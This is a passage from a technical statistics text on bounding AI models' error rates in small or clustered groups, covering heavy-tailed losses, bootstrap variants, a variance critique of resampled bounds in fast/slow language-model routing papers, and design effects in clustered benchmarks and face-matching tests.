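The Bahadur–Savage argument relies on risk that comes from very rare losses, and the limit on c restricts how much of the risk can come from them. The expression in r is never more than 1, so the inequality can't exclude any R unless n exceeds (c² + 1) × ln(1/alpha). For the heavy-tailed log-normal loss, c is 7.3, and the 90% bound is infinite with fewer than 126 examples. With 1,000 examples, the bound is 1.84 times the sample mean.

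Evaluators rarely know c, and assuming a limit on it can amount to assuming part of what they are trying to estimate. For a 0-1 loss with error rate p, c² + 1 equals 1/p, so assuming that c is at most 7 is the same as assuming that the error rate is at least 2%.

In their simulation, Bates and colleagues estimated c from the sample, so the bound was no longer guaranteed to hold. It still had valid coverage in every setting they tried, although it was much looser than the normal bound. This may be because the inequality is loose enough to make up for an estimate of c that is too low. With the harm scores from the previous section, a sample of 50 with four minor faults and no seriously harmful answer gives an estimated c of 3.4, while the true c is 5.05. The 95% Pinelis–Utev bound from that estimate is 12.7%, compared with 1.4% for the normal bound and a true risk of 2.8%. With the true c,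 the bound would be infinite for 50 examples. c cannot be estimated when every loss in the sample is zero.

### Smaller resamples

The m-out-of-n bootstrap is one fix for the infinite-variance case. It draws resamples of m losses, with m much smaller than n. If n is 1,000 and m is 50, the largest loss appears in only about 5% of resamples, so the largest value varies between resamples much as it would between fresh samples. The method is consistent if m grows without limit while m/n shrinks to zero. Subsampling works the same way but draws without replacement.

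The spread of means of 50 then has to be converted to the spread of means of 1,000, using a factor that depends on the tail index. The factor is sqrt(50/1,000), or 0.22, when the variance is finite, and 0.37 when the index is 1.5. Assuming a finite variance when the index is 1.5 makes the margin 39% too short. Romano and Wolf avoid this by subsampling T, whose scale doesn't depend on the index.

Romano and Wolf warn that the interval shrinks towards the sample mean if the subsample size m is nearly as large as the sample size n, and that it can also undercover if m is too small. They mention a suggested rule that sets m at about n / log log n, which is roughly half the sample for 1,000 examples. For a sample of that size, the theory permits choices of m as different as 50 and 500.

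Cornea and Davidson find both methods quite unreliable except in very large samples. They propose estimating the tail index and asymmetry, then simulating from a stable distribution with those values. This worked well in their simulations unless the index was close to 1 and the distribution was heavily skewed. Non-negative losses are the most skewed case possible, because their heavy tail is entirely on one side. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013), in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, note that subsampling methods, though consistent, give much wider confidence sets than the ordinary bootstrap.

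### Clipping and robust means

Clipping replaces every loss above a threshold c with c. The clipped loss is bounded, so a guaranteed bound exists for its mean, but that mean is lower than the group risk. For example, clipping the log-normal loss at 28.5 lowers its mean from 1 to 0.86. A valid upper bound on the clipped mean gets closer to 0.86 as the sample grows, so its coverage of the true risk of 1 falls towards zero.

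To bound the risk, the evaluator has to add back the average loss that clipping removed. The excess over c is never more than L² / (4c), so an upper bound on the average squared loss also gives one on the average excess. For the log-normal loss, the average square is 54.6 and the correction is 54.6 / 114, or 0.48, more than three times the 0.14 that clipping removed.

Clipping large values can only reduce the mean, so a lower bound computed from clipped data is still valid for the original mean, but an upper bound on a loss may be too low. Thomas and colleagues use clipping in off-policy evaluation, where a higher return is better and the evaluator wants a lower bound. On their 100,000 driving records, Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that can't be negative. An inequality that also uses the sample variance gave −129,703. Applying a version of that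 inequality to returns clipped at a threshold chosen on a separate twentieth of the data gave 0.154, close to the sample mean of 0.191.

Robust estimates of the mean also limit the influence of extreme losses. One such estimate, the median of means, splits the sample into equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, a block average has at most a 25% chance of falling more than 1.73 of its standard errors below the risk. With nine blocks, the median falls that far below only if at least five block averages do, which happens at most 4.9% of the time. Adding 5.2 × sigma / sqrt(n) to the median therefore gives a valid 95% upper bound for any loss with a known standard deviation sigma.

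At the 95% level, the median of means has no advantage over the sample mean, for which the same inequality gives a margin of 4.4 × sigma / sqrt(n). It does better at stricter levels. At 99.9%, the median of 33 block means needs a margin of about 10 × sigma / sqrt(n), while the sample mean needs 31.6 × sigma / sqrt(n). Both methods need an upper limit on sigma that doesn't come from the sample, because a sample that misses the largest losses underestimates sigma.

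### Bootstrap bounds on importance-weighted returns

Researchers have most often bootstrapped heavy-tailed data for safety purposes in off-policy evaluation. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compared three 95% lower bounds on the mean: the clipped bound, Student's t and the BCa bootstrap. The comparison used samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, with 100,000 trials. The clipped bound never failed. The t bound failed less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while BCa stayed near 5% at every sample size.

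These results are encouraging only for lower bounds, because right skew has the opposite effect on upper bounds. For 20 draws from this gamma distribution, the one-term formula gives a failure rate of about 1.5% for the normal lower bound and 8.5% for the normal upper bound. The gamma distribution is also a mild test, because all its moments are finite and its skewness is only 1.4, although Thomas and colleagues describe its upper tail as heavy, like that of importance-weighted returns.

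They also measured how often their full procedure wrongly declared a new policy safe. The rate was zero on a grid-navigation task and a marketing simulator, and below 0.6% on the driving task, against an allowed 5%. These rates don't measure coverage, because the procedure first searches for a policy that it predicts will do well, so few bad policies reach the test and the bound has few chances to approve one. The bootstrap is still useful in practice, since with BCa the procedure could guarantee improvements, at its nominal confidence, with as few as 50 records.

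Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, call such bounds "semi-safe" because they approximate the allowed error rate instead of guaranteeing it. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n reduces the variance but introduces a bias. With a single record, the weight cancels, so the estimate describes the old policy, not the new one. In a small reweighted subgroup, the same bias pulls the estimate towards the risk in the population that supplied the sample. For the hospital, it pulls the estimate away from the region's 7.6% and towards the clinic's 2.3%.

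*Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) studies estimates that predict the new policy's return directly, without importance weights. It proves that the bootstrap is valid for these estimates if there are enough data and the data include enough of the situations the new policy would encounter. It adds that these conditions often fail in practice and that the available workarounds give intervals that are biased or too wide.

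## Drawing more samples than there are data

The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws fewer losses than the sample contains, whereas *PAC Reasoning* and the group version by Huang and colleagues draw twice as many losses as there are calibration examples. They then apply the normal formula as if every draw were a new example, which makes the bound too low even when the group is large and the losses are well behaved.

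Both papers study the system described earlier, which keeps a fast language model's answer if its uncertainty score is low enough and otherwise calls a slow model. The loss is again 1 when the system gets a question wrong that the slow model would have got right. For a fixed threshold, the procedure for bounding the average loss is:

1. Pick one of the n calibration examples at random, leaving it available for later picks.
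2. With probability pi, query the slow model's answer and record Z = loss / pi. Otherwise record Z = 0.
3. Repeat until there are m values of Z, and compute their mean Z̄ and standard deviation S_Z.
4. Report the bound Z̄ + z × S_Z / sqrt(m).

Dividing by pi makes up for the skipped queries. When pi is 0.5, the procedure drops half of the losses it draws and counts the other half twice, so the average is still correct.

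Both papers use a 95% level and set pi to 0.5 and m to n / pi = 2n. Huang and colleagues run the procedure separately in each group. They write that they satisfy their assumption of valid coverage with "bootstrap-based methods combined with the central limit theorem".

### A formula for a fixed dataset

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) devised the procedure in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* for a different problem, labeling a dataset cheaply. A model labels the items it is confident about, experts label the rest, and the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset should be at most epsilon with probability 1 − alpha. To choose the confidence threshold, the procedure draws m items with replacement, collects expert labels for some of them, and computes the bound above.

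They treat the dataset as fixed, so the only randomness is in their own draws, and they bound the average error over those same n items. The formula is correct for that purpose, apart from the usual weaknesses of the normal approximation. As the number of draws m grows, the bound converges to that average error.

A router needs a different bound, because its threshold will apply to future questions. In the hospital example, the formula would bound the model's error rate on the 20 patients in the archive, but the hospital wants to know the error rate on future patients.

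### The missing half of the variance

Let M be the mean loss of all n calibration examples. The estimate misses the true risk by the sum of two errors:

Z̄ − R_g = (Z̄ − M) + (M − R_g)

The error Z̄ − M comes from the draws. Given the calibration set, the draws are independent and have mean M, and for a 0-1 loss the variance of Z̄ around M is about

(R_g / pi − R_g²) / m.

The reported standard error, S_Z / sqrt(m), estimates the square root of this variance. The error M − R_g is the sampling error of the calibration set, with variance R_g(1 − R_g) / n. That variance doesn't depend on m, and the reported standard error omits it. The two errors are uncorrelated, so the true variance is the sum of their variances.

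For a risk of 5%, with pi = 0.5 and m = 2n, the draws contribute 0.0488 / n to the variance and the calibration set contributes 0.0475 / n, for a total of 0.0963 / n. The reported standard error is therefore sqrt(0.0488 / 0.0963), or 0.71, times the true one. A margin of 1.645 reported standard errors is only 1.17 true ones, so under a normal approximation a nominal 95% bound covers about 88% of the time, before any loss from skewness. This figure comes from the variance formula, not from a published simulation.

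With m = n / pi, about n of the draws lead to a query, so Z̄ is close to the mean of a single bootstrap resample. The procedure adds almost exactly the margin that the ordinary normal bound would add to M, but it adds it to the mean of one resample, which has twice the variance of M. Changing pi doesn't help, because at low risks the two variances remain nearly equal whenever m = n / pi.

Drawing more samples makes the undercoverage worse. The table uses pi = 0.5 and a risk of 5%. Its last column is for 500 calibration examples and uses a bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which both papers offer as an alternative to the normal formula.

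| Draws per example, m / n | Reported standard error relative to the true one | Coverage of the 95% normal bound | Coverage of the 95% Hoeffding bound, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 91% | above 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 88% | above 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 75% | above 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 59% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 53% | 65% |

As the number of draws m grows with the group size n fixed, the margin shrinks to zero and the bound converges to the observed error rate M. Since M is below the true risk about half the time, coverage tends to about one half. For a group of 100 with five errors, the bound is typically around 8.6% with 200 draws and about 5.4% with 20,000, while the exact binomial bound is 10.2%.

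The first version of *PAC Reasoning* included a proof that the normal bound is valid as m goes to infinity, but in that limit the bound fails half the time. The proof treats the m values of Z as independent observations with a fixed mean. Once the calibration set is fixed, they are independent, but their mean is M, not the population mean. When the calibration set is treated as a random sample from the population, the draws are correlated, because any two have a 1 in n chance of being the same example. This correlation accounts for the missing term.

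Raising the number of resamples B in an ordinary bootstrap is harmless by comparison, because it never narrows the spread of the resample means. In the routing procedure, m is the size of the resample, and the formula divides by its square root, so raising m shrinks the margin.

For the group version, the size of the shortfall depends on whether m is twice the size of the group or twice the size of the whole calibration set. Huang and colleagues' algorithm takes one group's data as input and calls its size n, which gives m = 2n_g and the 88% coverage above. Elsewhere they use n for the size of the whole calibration set. If the experiments used that n to set m, a group of 43 in a calibration set of 300 would have 600 draws, and its coverage would be about 72%.

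### Small groups lose more

The calculation so far assumes that Z̄ is normally distributed. For 0-1 losses, one can compute the coverage exactly by summing binomial probabilities over the number of errors in the calibration set and the number of draws that are errors. With 100 examples, a risk of 5% and 200 draws, the resampled bound covers 77.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the ordinary normal bound, which uses each example once.

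Much of the difference arises because the draws can miss errors that the calibration set contains. MATH-500, one of the benchmarks in the group experiments, has seven subject categories and 300 calibration problems, so the average category has about 43. Suppose the risk at some threshold is just above the tolerance of 5%. A calibration set of 43 then has no errors 11% of the time. The 86 draws contain no errors 25% of the time, and when they do, the bound is zero and the threshold passes. With one error, the bound is 6.1% and the threshold fails. The category would therefore get an unsafe threshold about 25% of the time, rather than the 5% the evaluator had accepted.

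### Hoeffding's inequality on the draws

Both papers suggest replacing the normal formula with a concentration inequality when the sample is small. With losses between 0 and 1, their Hoeffding version adds

(1 / pi) × sqrt(ln(2 / alpha) / (2m))

to Z̄. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every sample size, so this looks like a remedy for small groups. But it is a statement about m independent draws and their mean, and the mean of these draws is M. The inequality bounds Z̄ − M rigorously and leaves out M − R_g, just as the normal formula does. The last column of the table shows the result: with 100 draws per example, a bound with a supposed finite-sample guarantee of 95% covers 89% of the time.

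At the published setting the omission does no harm, because the bound is very loose. With m = 2n, the margin is 1.92 / sqrt(n), which is 8.6 percentage points for 500 examples and 29 points for a group of 43. Even if no sampled example is an error, a group needs 577 examples before the bound falls to 8%, and 1,476 before it falls to 5%. With smaller groups the system would send every question to the slow model and save nothing. An evaluator who raised m to tighten the bound would remove the slack that made it safe.

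Adding sqrt(ln(2 / alpha) / (2n)) to the margin for the calibration set gives a valid bound on R_g. The original margin uses ln(2 / alpha) instead of ln(1 / alpha), which leaves half of alpha for the added term. For 500 examples the combined margin is 14.7 points, while applying Hoeffding's inequality once to the 500 original losses gives a margin of 5.5 points.

### What the group experiments measured

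Huang and colleagues compared a single threshold for all questions with one threshold per group on three benchmarks: MATH-500 (mathematics), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They repeated each experiment 100 times with random splits into calibration and test questions. These are the results for an uncertainty score based on the fast model's token probabilities:

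| | MATH-500 | ZebraLogic | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration questions | 300 | 500 | 224 |
| Tolerance | 5% | 8% | 15% |
| Mean test loss, single threshold | 3.1% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| Group gap, single threshold | 1.0 points | 10.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Mean test loss, group thresholds | 2.8% | 4.2% | 11.6% |
| Group gap, group thresholds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokens saved, single threshold | 57% | 28% | 9% |
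| Tokens saved, group thresholds | 43% | 11% | 14% |

The experiments do show that group thresholds lower the average loss of groups that a single threshold handles poorly, such as the largest ZebraLogic puzzles. The gap stayed at zero with two other uncertainty scores, with a second pair of models, and when the groups came from clustering the uncertainty scores.

Poor coverage can still occur with a gap of zero. The gap adds up the amounts by which the groups' average losses across runs exceed the tolerance, so a group can exceed the tolerance in some runs without adding to the gap. Huang and colleagues interpret a gap of zero to mean that no group exceeded the tolerance "in any trial", but the formula implies only that no group's average loss did.

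The averages are also almost certain to be below the tolerance. The rule picks a threshold whose upper bound is close to the tolerance, so the estimated loss there is below the tolerance by about the margin, and so is the true loss on average. Any positive margin is enough to keep the average below the tolerance. Suppose a group has 500 calibration examples, the tolerance is 5%, and the evaluator uses 50,000 draws. The margin is about 0.2 points, so the average loss would be about 4.8% and the gap would usually be zero, but the threshold would still be unsafe about 41% of the time.

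*PAC Reasoning* gives a real example of this. In its ZebraLogic experiment with a single threshold, the test loss averaged 6.2% across runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, against a tolerance of 8%. The November 2026 version also reports that the test loss stayed within the tolerance in 85 of 100 runs. Across six combinations of benchmark, models and score, that count ranged from 85 to 92.

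These counts are more informative than the mean, but as the paper acknowledges, they don't measure coverage of the population risk either, because the test loss has its own sampling error. If the calibration and test halves each have 500 questions, even a normal bound with the correct variance would keep the test loss within the tolerance in only about 88% of runs, and the resampled bound would do so in about 83%. An observed 85 out of 100 is consistent with both bounds.

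Test counts are even less useful for a single group. An average MATH-500 category has about 29 test problems, so two errors put its test loss at 6.9%, above the 5% tolerance. Even with a safe true loss of 3%, the test loss would exceed the tolerance in 22% of runs. Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for test loss, but with 29 problems and a 5% tolerance, it ensures only that the test loss will be at most 25%, with probability 85%. This guarantee also assumes that the upper bound is valid.

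Measuring coverage requires a setting where the true risk is known, such as the sparse-loss simulation in the appendix to *PAC Reasoning*. That simulation used each example once, so it did not test the coverage of the resampled bound.

The paper's "naive control" baseline gives some indication of what happens when m is very large. It picks the largest threshold at which the calibration mean is at most the tolerance, the rule that the resampled bound approaches as m grows. It kept the test loss within the tolerance in 36 of 100 runs on MATH-500 and in none on ZebraLogic, while theory predicts roughly half. The ZebraLogic result is odd, because in another of the paper's experiments on that dataset the same rule had a mean loss of 8.4% at a tolerance of 8.2%, about what one would expect.

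### The corrected claim

The November 2026 version of *PAC Reasoning* separates the error of the draws from the error of the calibration set. It states that the normal-approximation result holds for a fixed calibration pool and doesn't by itself establish coverage of the population risk. Its main theorem now requires a bound that is valid for the population risk at each threshold, with the probability taken over both the calibration data and the draws. The theorem is correct, but the main experiments still use the resampled normal bound with m = 2n, which doesn't meet this condition.

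The new version also treats separately the case where the questions to be answered are the calibration pool itself, as when a company has a fixed batch of 10,000 documents to process. The resampled bound then works as Candès and colleagues intended, and the guarantee holds even if the documents aren't a random sample from anything. The new version adds that the guarantee doesn't carry over to a new population.

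A January 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues still relies on the original assumption. Their proof that each group is safe is sound if the bound is valid, but the algorithm does not guarantee the assumption it is supposed to satisfy.

### Using each example once

The simplest correction is to drop the resampling and apply the normal formula to the n original losses. An evaluator who wants to keep the draws can add the missing variance instead, which for a 0-1 loss gives

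UCB_g = Z̄ + z × sqrt(S_Z² / m + Z̄(1 − Z̄) / n).

As m grows, this converges to the ordinary normal bound, as it should.

Resampling could still be worthwhile if the slow model's answers were expensive. With m = n / pi, the draws query only about 63% of the calibration examples at least once, according to the calculation in *PAC Reasoning*, because many queries repeat. But repeated queries provide no new information, and there is a better way to save the same amount: go through the examples once and query each with probability 0.63, weighting the losses by 1 / 0.63. The n weighted losses are then independent observations of the population, and the ordinary formula S / sqrt(n) applies to them without any correction. For 100 examples and a risk of 5%:

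| Method | Slow-model answers needed | True standard error | Typical 95% margin | Coverage before skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling, published formula | 63 | 3.1 points | 3.6 points | 88% |
| Resampling, missing variance added | 63 | 3.1 points | 5.1 points | 95% |
| One pass, each example queried with probability 0.63 | 63 | 2.8 points | 4.6 points | 95% |
| Every example once | 100 | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 95% |

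The published formula uses only 63 of the 100 answers but has the margin of a method that uses all of them. Huang and colleagues define the calibration set as questions paired with the slow model's answers, so in their setting all the answers already exist and using every example once requires no extra queries. Partial querying is more useful when the query probabilities differ between examples, as Candès and colleagues allow, so that most queries go to examples where the model is likely to be wrong.

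None of these corrections is enough for groups that have too few errors. In the MATH-500 category of 43 problems, using each example once reduces the chance of an unsafe threshold from 25% to 11%, which is still more than double the allowed 5%. For such groups, the evaluator needs the exact binomial bound or another method that doesn't rely on the normal approximation.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, developed one for a system that learns its threshold while it is in use. It has no calibration set to resample, and each incoming question counts once:

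1. The fast model answers the question and receives an uncertainty score. If the score is at or above the current threshold, the system calls the slow model.
2. If the score is below the threshold, the system usually keeps the fast answer, but with a small probability it calls the slow model anyway. Without these extra calls it would never learn about errors below the threshold. It weights each observed loss by one over the probability of the call.
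3. For every candidate threshold, the system keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each question it multiplies the score by 1 + lambda × (epsilon − Z), where Z is the weighted loss and lambda is a stake fixed before the question arrives. The score grows when losses are below the tolerance and shrinks when they are above it.
4. Going from the most cautious candidate upwards, the system accepts thresholds as long as their scores are at least 1 / alpha, which is 20 at the 95% level.

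If a threshold is unsafe, its score doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore check the scores after each question without weakening the guarantee. Since every question is a fresh draw from the population, there is no calibration mean to mistake for the true risk. On Magpie, a benchmark of user requests, with a tolerance of 8%, the method sent 19% of questions to the slow model and saved 41% of the tokens, while the observed loss stayed below the tolerance.

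## Examples that are not independent

The routing procedure undercovers because it counts several draws of one example as new information. A calibration set can contain the same kind of repetition before resampling. Suppose the hospital has 200 labelled scans, ten from each of its 20 patients with the rare condition. If a patient's anatomy causes the model to make an error on one scan, it will probably cause errors on the others.

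Language-model evaluations have the same problem. Reading-comprehension tests ask several questions about each passage, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that the benchmark MGSM translates each question into many languages. Safety testers often sample several responses to one prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, for which testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all. Four prompts produced at least one response worse than a fixed refusal. The card doesn't give the number of bad responses, which could be from 4 to 20, so the rate per response could be from 0.2% to 1.2%.

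### The design effect

Call a set of related items a cluster. Let k be the number of items in each cluster and rho the correlation between the losses of two items from the same cluster. The variance of the sample mean M then follows in three steps:

1. The variance of M is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of items, including each item with itself, divided by n².
2. An item's covariance is sigma² with itself, rho × sigma² with each of the k − 1 other items in its cluster, and zero with everything else.
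3. Adding these up over n items and dividing by n² gives sigma² / n × [1 + (k − 1) × rho].

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Kish in 1965. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would estimate the mean as precisely.

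For the hospital, k is 10. If rho is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, and the 200 scans give about as much information as 54 independent scans. The true standard error is sqrt(3.7), or 1.92, times the ordinary formula's. A margin of 1.645 reported standard errors is therefore only 0.86 true standard errors, and a nominal 95% bound covers the true error rate about 80% of the time, before any loss from skewness.

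More scans of the same patients hardly help. With 20 patients and rho = 0.3:

| Scans per patient | Total scans | Effective sample size | Coverage of the ordinary 95% normal bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 95% |
| 5 | 100 | 45 | 87% |
| 10 | 200 | 54 | 80% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 64 | 66% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 65 | 62% |

With 20 passages and a correlation of rho = 0.3 between errors on the same passage, the effective sample size can never exceed 20 / 0.3, or about 67, but the ordinary formula keeps shrinking the margin as questions are added. A small correlation also matters when each passage has many questions. With 100 questions per passage and rho = 0.03, the design effect is about 4, so the effective sample size is about a quarter of the number of questions.

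Few evaluations report rho. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, each of 120 prompts received 20 answers. The design effect for one comparison between query languages was 3.83, which corresponds to a rho of about 0.15. Pooling the two languages raised the design effect to 5.35, because the difference between the languages then counted as variation between prompts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a similar distortion from pooling when a language model judges the same item repeatedly. An evaluator should therefore estimate rho within the group that the bound covers.

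### What bounds do when they ignore the clusters

Suppose the model errs on 10 of the 200 scans. The ordinary normal bound is 7.5%. A percentile bootstrap that draws scans one at a time also gives 7.5%, because it treats scans of the same patient as independent. Multiplying the normal margin by 1.92 to account for their correlation raises the bound to 9.9%.

The exact binomial bound fails too, because it also assumes independence. Suppose the true error rate is 2%, and the patients' individual error rates follow a beta distribution with rho = 0.3. The chance of no errors in 200 scans is then 17.6%, ten times what it would be with independent scans. The exact 95% upper bound after 200 scans with no errors is 1.5%, so the bound is below the true rate in at least 17.6% of samples.

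Some evaluators put the effective sample size into the binomial formula. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this a first-order heuristic because the design effect describes only the variance. With no errors and an effective size of 54, the heuristic gives a bound of 5.4%, while the beta model with rho = 0.3 gives 3.4%. The heuristic is too cautious here, but it depends on knowing rho, and a sample without errors contains almost no information about it.

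### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

The clustered standard error doesn't require a value for rho. Suppose one patient accounts for six of the ten errors, another for two, and two more for one each, while the other 16 patients have none. The calculation is:

1. Subtract M, which is 0.05, from every loss, and add up the results for each patient. This gives 5.5 for the patient with six errors, 1.5 for the patient with two, 0.5 for those with one and −0.5 for those with none.
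2. Square the 20 totals and add them. The sum is 37.
3. Take the square root and divide by the number of scans: 6.08 / 200, or 3.0 percentage points.

The ordinary standard error is 1.5 points. With the clustered standard error, the 95% normal bound is 10.0%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* calls the clustered formula a "sliding scale". It gives about the same answer as the ordinary formula if the losses within a cluster are uncorrelated, and it counts each cluster as one observation if those losses are identical.

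The cluster bootstrap resamples patients instead of scans:

1. Draw 20 patients at random from the 20, with replacement.
2. Include all ten scans of each drawn patient, once for every time that patient was drawn.
3. Compute the mean loss of the resulting 200 scans.
4. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile.

In this example the bound is 10.5%.

### Why a few clusters are not enough

Both methods estimate the variation between patients from only 20 patient totals. They therefore have the same two problems as the percentile bound in small groups, a spread that is too narrow and a z quantile where t would be better. These problems now depend on the number of clusters, G, instead of n_g. With ten patients, a nominal 95% bound fails 7.7% of the time, the same rate as with ten independent examples, even if the patients' average losses are normally distributed.

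When errors are rare, error rates per patient are far from normally distributed. With a 5% error rate and rho = 0.3, they have a standard deviation of 12 points, so most patients have almost no errors and a few have many. Without the patient who had six errors, the sample would have had four errors in 190 scans from 19 patients, and the clustered bound would have been 4.1% instead of 10.0%. Samples with no errors are also more common than with independent scans. With ten patients, ten scans each and a true rate of 2%, the beta model gives a 42% chance of no errors, and both bounds are then zero.

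*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the economists Cameron and Miller on why clustered variance estimates tend to be too low, and gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time reject it 8% to 12% of the time. When each person is a cluster, a rare group will often have fewer than 50 clusters, however many images or answers each person supplies.

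Economists have developed corrections for this situation, including the t quantile with G − 1 degrees of freedom and the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster and randomly flips the sign of all its deviations together. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, says that the wild bootstrap sometimes works remarkably well with very few clusters but tends to get worse as clusters become fewer and less alike. The method also has only 2^G possible resamples. With four patients there are 16, and one of them is the original data, so a test that counts it can't reach a p-value below 1/16, or 6.25%. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the only known theoretical analysis of the method for a small, fixed number of clusters needs rather restrictive assumptions about how similar the clusters are.

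If every patient has the same number of scans, a simpler option is to average each patient's losses. These averages are independent numbers between 0 and 1, so any bound that is valid for graded losses applies to them, with the number of patients as the sample size.

### Error rates in face matching

Face verification involves a more complicated kind of dependence. A system decides whether two photographs show the same person. It makes a false rejection when it decides that two photographs of one person show different people, and a false accept when it decides that photographs of two different people show the same person. Researchers usually compare every photograph in a test set with every other, so 50 people with five photographs each give 500 same-person comparisons and 30,625 different-person ones.

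For false rejections, each person is a cluster. For false accepts, a comparison of Ann with Bob is related to every other comparison that involves either of them. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, split the variance of the false-accept rate into a part from each pair of people and a part from pairs that share a person. With G people, the covariance between pairs that share a person has 2(G − 2) times the weight of a single pair's variance. For 50 people that is 96 times, so a correlation of 0.01 between such pairs almost doubles the variance of the false-accept rate.

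They simulated 50 people with five photographs each, set the decision threshold to produce a known error rate, and repeated this up to 1,000 times. They compared six kinds of interval. These are the results for false accepts:

| Method | How it treats shared people | Coverage at a 1% rate | Coverage at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Wilson | Treats all comparisons as independent | Too low | Too low |
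| Subsets bootstrap | Draws people, and keeps all comparisons of each drawn person | Too low | Too low |
| Two-level bootstrap | Does the same, then resamples the comparisons | Too low | Too low |
| Vertex bootstrap | Draws people, and weights each pair by the product of both people's counts | Close to nominal | Too high |
| Double-or-nothing bootstrap | Gives each person weight 0 or 2, and multiplies the two weights in a pair | Close to nominal | Too high |
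| Adjusted Wilson | Uses an effective sample size that allows for shared people | Close to nominal | Close to nominal |

The subsets bootstrap resembles an ordinary cluster bootstrap, but it weights each pair by only one of its two people. Drawing a person twice should double their effect whether they are first or second in a pair, but this method doubles it in only one of those positions. When shared people account for most of the variance, the standard error is therefore about half as large as it should be. Under the normal approximation, a two-sided 95% interval would then cover the true value only about 67% of the time.

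Adding more people made the naive Wilson interval worse. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of people, and the interval narrows accordingly, but the information grows only about as fast as the number of people.

The adjusted Wilson interval uses the usual Wilson formula with an effective sample size. For an observed error rate M, this size is M(1 − M) divided by an estimate of the variance of M that allows for examples sharing people. For false rejections, Fogliato and colleagues never let the effective sample size fall below the number of people. This minimum matters when the sample has no errors, because the ratio is then zero divided by zero.

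At false rejection rates of 1% or 10%, only the naive Wilson interval undercovered. At 0.1%, all the bootstraps undercovered severely, because at least 61% of samples contain no errors. With 50 people and no false rejections, the adjusted Wilson interval extends to 7.1%. It covers the true rate but is too wide to certify a system that needs a rate below 1%.

Fogliato and colleagues then drew groups of 50 people from MORPH, a collection of about 400,000 mugshots. The vertex, double-or-nothing and adjusted Wilson intervals had roughly nominal coverage for false accepts at 0.1% and 1% and for false rejections at 10%. For false rejections at 1%, every interval undercovered. At the lowest rates, the two bootstraps fell well short of nominal coverage, and the adjusted Wilson interval did better. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that photographs taken on the same day may share a camera or lighting,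 which would also make different people's results dependent, and clustering by person would not account for that.

They recommend the adjusted Wilson interval, with the vertex and double-or-nothing bootstraps as alternatives when errors aren't rare for the sample size. Their evidence is for two-sided intervals, so it doesn't establish that the upper bound alone has nominal coverage.

### Clustered questions in language-model tests

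Bowyer and colleagues also tested clustered standard errors, on simulated benchmarks of the same sizes as in their experiment with independent questions. They generated each benchmark as follows:

1. Draw the model's overall accuracy theta uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a number d from an exponential distribution with mean 1. A small d makes the clusters very different from each other.
3. For each cluster, draw its own accuracy from a beta distribution with parameters d × theta and d × (1 − theta).
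4. Mark each question in the cluster right or wrong at random, with that accuracy.

One study compared normal, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, each with and without accounting for clusters, along with Wilson and exact binomial intervals, which assume independence. Only the Bayesian interval that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. In small samples, the normal interval undercovered even with a clustered standard error.

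This is a severe test of methods that ignore clusters, because rho in this model equals 1 / (1 + d), which averages about 0.6, four times the value implied by the naming study. The comparison also omits a strong alternative, the adjusted Wilson interval that Fogliato and colleagues recommend. That interval could be applied here, although Bowyer and colleagues say they know of no readily available frequentist method for such data.

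The Bayesian method draws many pairs of theta and d from their priors, weights each pair by the probability it gives to the observed number of correct answers in each cluster, and resamples the pairs by weight. The interval comes from the percentiles of the resampled theta values. The method assumes that cluster accuracies follow a beta distribution, that clusters are independent, and that the two priors are reasonable.

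The simulated data satisfied all of these assumptions, so correct average coverage was guaranteed, as it was with independent questions. With data from other priors, Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than that of the CLT methods, which have poor coverage in small samples.

In a rare group, the prior on d can determine the upper limit. Suppose the hospital's model makes no errors on its 200 scans. If scans of the same patient were independent, the Bayesian 95% upper limit on the error rate would be 1.5%. If they always agreed, it would be 13.3%, because the 200 scans would count as only 20 observations. A sample without errors can't show how often scans of one patient agree, so where the limit falls in that range depends mostly on the prior.

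## Bounding many groups at once

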